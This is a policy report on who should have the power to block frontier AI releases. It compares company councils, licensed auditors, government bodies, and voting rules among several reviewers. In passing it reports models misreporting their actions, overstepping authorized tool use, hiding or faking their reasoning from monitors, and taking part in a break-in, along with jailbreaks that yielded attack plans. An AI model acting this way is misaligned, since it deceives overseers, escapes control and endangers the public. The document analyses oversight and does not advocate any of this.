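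Google DeepMind's internal councils can approve a release without the agreement of anyone outside Google. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level can go on general release only after a corporate body, such as the AGI Safety Council, has found the safety case adequate.

All three companies also write the standard that their own reviewers apply, and they can lower it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Even a fully independent committee could do little about such a change if its only job were to check that the company followed its framework.

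### How the internal vetoes have worked

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had improved in other ways, and gave up less often when a task became hard. But in some tests it misreported its own actions, and it tried to use external tools even when that could be unsafe, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain also said that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify.

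News of the decision came out at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. A model that served customers well but helped a few of them attack others would be a harder test. The press accounts do not identify who at OpenAI made the decision, so it is unclear whether the advisory group or the board committee had to overrule anyone.

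By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

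OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even at a cost.

The sources were anonymous, and nobody has measured how many of their colleagues agree. The models they worried about were also still unreleased, as one would expect if the internal vetoes were working. But the employees closest to the tests had no veto and did not trust the executives who had one. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this, because unreleased models were responsible for it.

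An internal veto also depends on staff being willing to report bad news. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The news agency AP reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how information was communicated to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

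Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's evidence. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may share less with future evaluators. That would weaken outside audits as well as internal review, because auditors learn much of what they know from staff.

### The September accord and its deadlines

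The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 provides for outside auditors but does not give them a veto. They assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore pass its audit with controls that work as designed but are too weak for the model. The independent board committee receives the auditors' reports and is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not mention a power to stop a release, so a committee has that power only if its company grants it.

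On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By December 31 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, including controls against models that get into outside systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the one for the standards, so some auditors may start work before they have definite standards to audit against.

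Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such promises may not last. In July 2023 the Biden administration published voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Others may have kept their promises without saying so, but outsiders had no way to enforce them.

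The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told reporters that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, because their behavior is harder to explain (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)). That difficulty is a reason to have outside auditors, but it also limits what they can find.

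### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed plan for private auditors in July 2026. Their House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private auditor. The requirement would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

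**Licensing.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. An applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the auditor materially departs from its plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection. In the last case, the auditor can keep its license if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The auditor therefore has a strong reason to put every weakness it finds in writing.

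Under the bill, protection is adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An auditor would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, but safety tests do not measure benefits.

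**From a finding to an order.** The auditor can report a problem at several points, but only the Commerce Secretary can stop anything.

| Step | Time limit | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reports to Commerce and the developer | At least every six months | None |
| The developer replies, and the auditor gives an opinion on the reply | 14 days, then 7 days | None |
| The auditor reports that an earlier finding no longer holds | 7 days | None |
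| The auditor refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary | As soon as practicable, 72 hours at most | None until the Secretary acts |
| The Secretary issues a provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at the latest | Suspends or restricts development, release or internal use |
| The Secretary issues a final order with written findings | Lapses after 90 days; renewable on new findings | The same |

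The Secretary does not have to act on a referral and has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A developer that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Orders can cover a model that only the developer's staff use, so the Secretary could act in cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

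The bill does not require anyone outside the company to approve a model before release. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether to deploy. It must also publish a report on each new model, but it may do so on launch day. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, considers it a critical gap that no auditor or official ever has to decide whether to block the model.

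The six-month cycle widens the gap. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol within eleven weeks, so all three could have come out between two regular reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a significant change to a model, but the developer does not have to wait for the result.

If an auditor finds the protection inadequate but the danger not yet imminent, the developer must respond in writing and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can still release the model. The Under Secretary's rules may require corrective action in some circumstances, but the bill does not specify which. Bad publicity might persuade a company to wait, particularly if its customers are banks or hospitals, but the model could already have been out for a month by the time the report appears.

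The emergency order would also become the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule probably would not have prevented Lutnick's June letter on Fable 5, which was based on the possibility of foreign military users, and a later Secretary could avoid the bill's procedure by giving a similar reason.

The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The changes would require more incident reporting and set disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

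The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing their own frontier safety rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which compares the three states' laws with an earlier draft of the bill. Trahan's outline of November 19 would override only state laws that are less protective than the bill, but a week later she had not published new bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

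Obernolte hopes the House will pass his summer legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Auditors on the developer's payroll

Supporters of the bill like its flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that Congress should not write detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. Licensed auditors can update their methods without a new statute. Fathom, an organization that promotes this model, adds that competing auditors will improve their methods and that the government can remove auditors whose work fails in practice.

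Sexton sees two more advantages. Private auditors may keep up with developers that release models every few months, while a government agency such as CAISI might not. They could also insulate decisions from the White House, although the FRONTIER Act loses much of this benefit by leaving every order to a member of the president's cabinet.

The main objection is that developers choose and pay their auditors. An auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one, so competition can lower standards as well as raise them. For the required annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, the bill forbids any payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the auditor and the developer. It has no such rule on payment for the verification organizations, which do the more important work of judging whether the framework is adequate. The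 Under Secretary would have to cover their conflicts of interest by regulation. The bill also does not limit a developer's freedom to replace an auditor after a critical report.

The threat of losing a license is supposed to offset this pressure, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment to check an auditor's findings. This could expose a lenient auditor before a disaster, but only if the government has staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

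Liability will add little pressure on auditors to be careful, because the bill makes a licensed auditor immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A careless auditor would therefore risk little beyond its license. There is still a case for immunity, since few firms would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them.

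One remedy is for Commerce to assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. The developer would still fund the work, but it could not reward a favorable report with another contract. But officials would gain influence over the choice of auditor, which is a drawback if private auditors are meant to keep politics out.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a test case for a regulator relying on people paid by the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes manufacturers to do part of the work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

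For the 737 MAX, this work included much of the safety assessment of the flight controls. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

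In 2020 investigators for the House transportation committee found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about important problems and not told the agency. One concerned a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. The investigators also cited an internal 2016 survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded reported perceiving undue pressure.

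The FAA made its own mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the plane, but it warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It did not ground the MAX until after the second crash. A Commerce Secretary could likewise delay acting on an auditor's referral.

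Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and a manufacturer that interferes with these employees faces penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can override the pilot. The FAA may not delegate certain findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

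These changes reduced the pressure but did not remove it. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order of layoffs.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of Boeing's problems because its auditors would work for separate firms and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. A developer that refused them access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In other ways, the bill is weaker than the aviation system was even before the crashes. DLA Piper notes that an earlier draft protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported violations. The version introduced in July has no such section. Under the bill, a new AI model could also reach millions of users before its auditor had examined it, whereas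 the MAX could not carry passengers until the FAA had certified it.

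## Giving the veto to a government body

A government veto would give the final decision to someone the developer does not pay. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for a law under which the government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) does not specify which part of the government should set those standards. A cabinet secretary, an intelligence agency, a technical office and a commission could reach different decisions about the same model because they know different things and answer to different people.

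### Four possible holders

| Holder | What it can know | Speed | Who can dismiss the people in charge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or White House | Any secret, but test results only through others | Hours | The president; for the president, the voters | Blocks after an alarm, releases when the alarm has passed |
| Security agency, such as the NSA | Secret intelligence on attackers; less about ordinary uses | Days or weeks | The president | Wrongful block |
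| Civilian expert unit, such as CAISI | Detailed test results; secrets only with other agencies' help | Weeks | The Commerce Secretary | Late or incomplete review |
| Commission with fixed terms | What its staff and hearings bring out; secrets if members have clearance | Weeks or months | Probably the president, at any time | Late decision |

Ministers can act fastest. Lutnick forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning. But ministers' incentives are political. An attack that used a model they had cleared would do them serious political damage, and so would a slump in AI stocks. According to the Associated Press, Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he sees as an engine of the stock market. These incentives favor release when there has been no recent scare, but they may not after an alarming warning. Ministers could therefore be too lenient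 at some times and too strict at others, which developers can't plan around and Congress can't correct by making the standard stricter or looser.

The NSA probably knows more than any other candidate about how foreign hackers work. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants the agency to review models, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But NSA officials would take the blame for an attack and very little for a delayed product, so they are likely to block too many releases. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws is more useful for breaking in while nobody else has it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether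 that motivated a classified decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, worries that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

CAISI has the most practice at testing models from several developers. But developers can currently stop cooperating whenever they like, which gives its staff a reason to stay on good terms with them. A statutory veto would end that dependence but would probably give CAISI the usual bias of product regulators toward delay, because the public blames them for approving harmful products and rarely notices useful ones they delayed. Sexton gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to act and in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had already used for years. CAISI's leaders also lack job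 security. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days.

A commission would have several members with fixed, overlapping terms, usually from both parties. Dissenting members could publish their reasons, which would make a politically motivated decision harder to hide. But the members would need time to read their staff's findings, deliberate and vote. They would also deal with the same few developers for years, and some would hope to work for one afterwards. Fixed terms once protected commissioners from dismissal, but a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 probably ended that protection.

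### Powers that governments already have

Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains a power to take a frontier model off the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, the Commission may request a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can back this request with a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

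This power has applied since August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change the date for general-purpose models.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's AI Office is supposed to escalate in steps. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts and access to the source code. Only then would it normally turn to Article 93, and it can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

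Under Article 93, the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has only the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The harshest measure therefore has the vaguest condition, and a developer cannot tell from the article what would get its model withdrawn.

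The EU does not require approval before release. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers to be used if dialogue is not enough.

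The European Commission could act too slowly. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in under three months. At the pace of the platform cases, the Commission would still be investigating a model after most customers had moved to its successor. It can move faster because it can request a model's withdrawal without first imposing a fine, but the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

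China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Its 2023 Interim Measures cover generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, manages the registries.

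*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how Chinese regulators turned a filing requirement into a veto. China began with a light registration duty for algorithms in 2022. Over time, officials withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and consistent with "core socialist values". Companies could not launch without an accepted filing, so officials could set conditions that were not in the original rules.

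American states have regulated frontier AI without making developers wait for an official's approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anyone who held a veto could still use the reports as evidence, although most of it would arrive after the release.

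### American proposals for mandatory review

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days. The department is civilian but runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it combines some of the strengths of CAISI and the NSA. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part. Those that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

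Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes deployment under the bill as conditional on compliance with a testing program. A developer that submits its model and hands over what the department asks for has complied, even if the test results are alarming. The bill would therefore ensure that the government sees the model before the public does, but the power to block a release would have to come from a later law, for which the department would draw up a plan. Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reports that the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later.

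Third Way's plan, which Sexton wrote in August 2026, would create a veto by barring the public release of any model that fails its review. It would cover any company releasing a frontier model in the United States, wherever the company is based. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies. Each decision to block or release would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. But Sexton does not choose between CAISI and private auditors as the reviewer. He also sets no deadline, and his only test is whether the model is safe to release. Anthropic and the government disagreed on these points in June.

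Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill, as MeriTalk describes it, is the closest thing in Congress to a worked-out government veto. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information on training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is broader than the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

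The NSA would have 30 days and could extend that by another 30. In general, the developer could then deploy only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This default protects developers from an agency that never answers, but an overworked agency would let models through unexamined.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would create a power of recall by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a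 new model in its first months, because it would have had no revenue the year before. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, yet it would not have covered that incident, which began inside an internal evaluation.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the negotiators were debating a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

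Members will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with full attendance, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

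### Arguments against a government veto

A government veto could delay releases, holding up defensive tools as well as sales. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao also quotes Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, who would accept a review that took "a few days or a few weeks" but feared a bloated bureaucracy.

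A statutory deadline deals with much of this. CAISI's extra tests on GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks, so a 30-day limit may be realistic. Repeated review is a harder problem. If every substantial modification starts a new 30-day period, a developer that has found a better safeguard might have to wait a month to install it. Under Gottheimer's bill, the extent of this problem would depend largely on how the Commerce Department defined "substantial". An exemption for changes that only tighten safeguards would avoid the worst cases.

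Language models produce text about politics, history and religion, so whoever can block a model can try to influence what it writes. Loesel argues that an administration could extract concessions from developers because they would need its approval to earn revenue. Officials might first ask for proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He regards China as a warning and recommends that CAISI continue its voluntary testing.

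Loesel published this on May 7, 2026, and events over the next two months weakened the case for his alternative. Voluntary testing was already in place when Lutnick shut down Fable 5 and when the White House limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Officials did both without a licensing law, so Sexton describes a standing government veto as the status quo. The Institute for Law & AI argues that officials are relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, and wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

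A statute that limited the reviewer to listed dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would let a developer object that its model's political opinions were not on the list. This does not fully answer Loesel, since officials who hold up a model on security grounds can still mention other complaints in private, and a permanent office would give every future administration the chance to do so. His comparison with China is weaker as a forecast, because Beijing built its reviews into a system that already controlled information. The danger also depends on who holds the veto. A White House that is arguing with a company about politics has more reason to misuse a cyber review than a technical office does.

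A government veto risks capture by incumbents. Large developers can pay for long reviews and specialist lawyers that a newcomer may not be able to afford. They also have the expertise that officials need when they write the rules. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, complained in September that AI executives were asking for regulation along with an antitrust exemption and a part in writing it, and he answered "no, no, no".

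Congress can exempt small companies, and most of the bills do so through thresholds for computing power or revenue. But thresholds don't help a well-funded newcomer about to release its first frontier model. It would have the least experience with the process of any applicant, and its established rivals would gain from each month of delay. A fixed deadline helps too, because a reviewer that must answer everyone within 30 days has less room to favor companies it knows.

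**Foreign and open-weight models.** An American veto can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights. If a Chinese model such as Kimi or Qwen offers the same dangerous help as a blocked American model, the block hurts the American developer and its customers without protecting anybody. For example, in Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had got Fable to find.

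The objection is weaker for a model well ahead of its foreign rivals, because even a few months give defenders time to patch. Governments can also restrict who uses a foreign model. The EU's power applies to models on its market wherever they come from. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and block agencies from buying software that relies on them. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

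The case for the veto is therefore narrower. A veto is most useful when the capability is new, and when an American company plans to publish weights, which it could never take back. Blocking a release does little good once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, so a reviewer has to know what foreign models can do as well as what the model under review can do.

### Budgets and staff

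If developers can release a model once the review deadline passes, a veto works only when the reviewer can finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could launch if CAISI missed the deadline, so the institute concludes that the requirement would constrain them only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

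Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, while Sexton gives its budget as $15 million, citing a May 2026 article from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The larger figure may include money from outside the annual allocation, but Sexton does not break it down. The Associated Press figure is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year, and $15 million would be nearly a fifth. The difference matters little in practice, because on either figure CAISI would have to clear every frontier release by a legal deadline with far less money than AISI, which has no such duty.

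Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would have greatly increased CAISI's funding, authorizing $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is slightly more than AISI's implied budget. Sexton regards this as the minimum whether CAISI reviews models itself or oversees private auditors. But an authorization only sets what Congress may spend, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. A hostile Congress or president could weaken the veto through the budget without repealing it.

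The task is at least limited, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. The institute suggests that at this scale a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry, which would have to be built from scratch. The NSA already has far more people and money than CAISI, which is a practical argument for Gottheimer's choice.

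### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has traditionally protected regulators from the White House by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on removal was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case such commissions had relied on.

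Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officers who use that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. According to the Court, executive power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on behalf of the United States. More generally, an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

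If an AI commission could order a company to hold back a model, the president could probably dismiss any of its members the day before a vote, even if Congress gave them six-year terms.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the protection of its governors on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case before firing her. On either account, there is little hope of similar protection for a new AI commission, which would have no comparable history.

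Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence. It can require Senate confirmation of each member or a quorum for any action. It can also require a supermajority vote on a commission balanced between the parties, so that at least one member from outside the president's party must agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

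The effect of a deadlock on releases depends on the default rule. If developers may release a model when the deadline passes without a decision, a president who wants it released can dismiss enough members to break the quorum and wait. If developers must withhold the model until the body decides, breaking the quorum blocks every release. Congress would therefore have to design the quorum and the default together.

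The ruling may leave Congress more room to protect testers from dismissal than to protect decision-makers. The Court did not address "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department. Earlier cases had allowed Congress to protect some of them if they had limited duties and no policymaking authority. A chief tester who measures models and reports the results fits that description better than a commissioner who blocks releases, although lower courts may extend *Slaughter* to both.

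Congress also has its own tester. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO investigators covertly tested jailbreaks on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four refused at first, but each produced a viable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing and possible legislation on mandatory testing before release.

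The GAO could not take over the veto, because the Constitution does not let an arm of Congress carry out the laws. It was also slow by AI standards. It tested the versions publicly available in the spring and published its report on November 18, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models.

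## One veto or several: how the voting rule changes the errors

Congress could divide the decision among several bodies instead of giving one a veto. It could require all of them to approve a release, accept the approval of any one, or count votes. In June 2026 officials improvised something like the first arrangement for Fable 5, which returned only after several agency heads approved. The choice of rule matters even if every reviewer is honest and competent, because it determines how their mistakes combine.

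### Approval by all or by any

The basic result comes from Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), published in the American Economic Review in 1986. The paper compares a bureaucracy, where a project needs the approval of two offices in turn, with a market, where either of two firms can take it up. Each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. If the reviewers judge independently and both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability p². If one approval is enough, the probability is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

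The second probability is larger by 2p(1 − p), for good and bad projects alike. Requiring both approvals therefore lets through fewer bad projects than accepting either one, but it also stops more good ones. With n reviewers, the probability of approval is pⁿ if all must approve and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if one approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cases in between, where at least k of n reviewers must approve. The probability is then the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n.

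Requiring every reviewer's approval is the same as letting any reviewer block a release, provided that everyone votes. If one reviewer misses the deadline and the others approve, the approval requirement blocks the release and the veto rule allows it, so a statute needs a default rule for missing votes as well as a voting rule.

### A worked example

Suppose one AI model in ten is unsafe. Each reviewer blocks 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, and the reviewers make mistakes independently. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

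| Rule | Wrongful releases, share of all models | Wrongful blocks, share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 2% | 9% |
| Either of two may block | 0.4% | 17.1% |
| Both of two must agree to block | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 1.04% | 2.52% |

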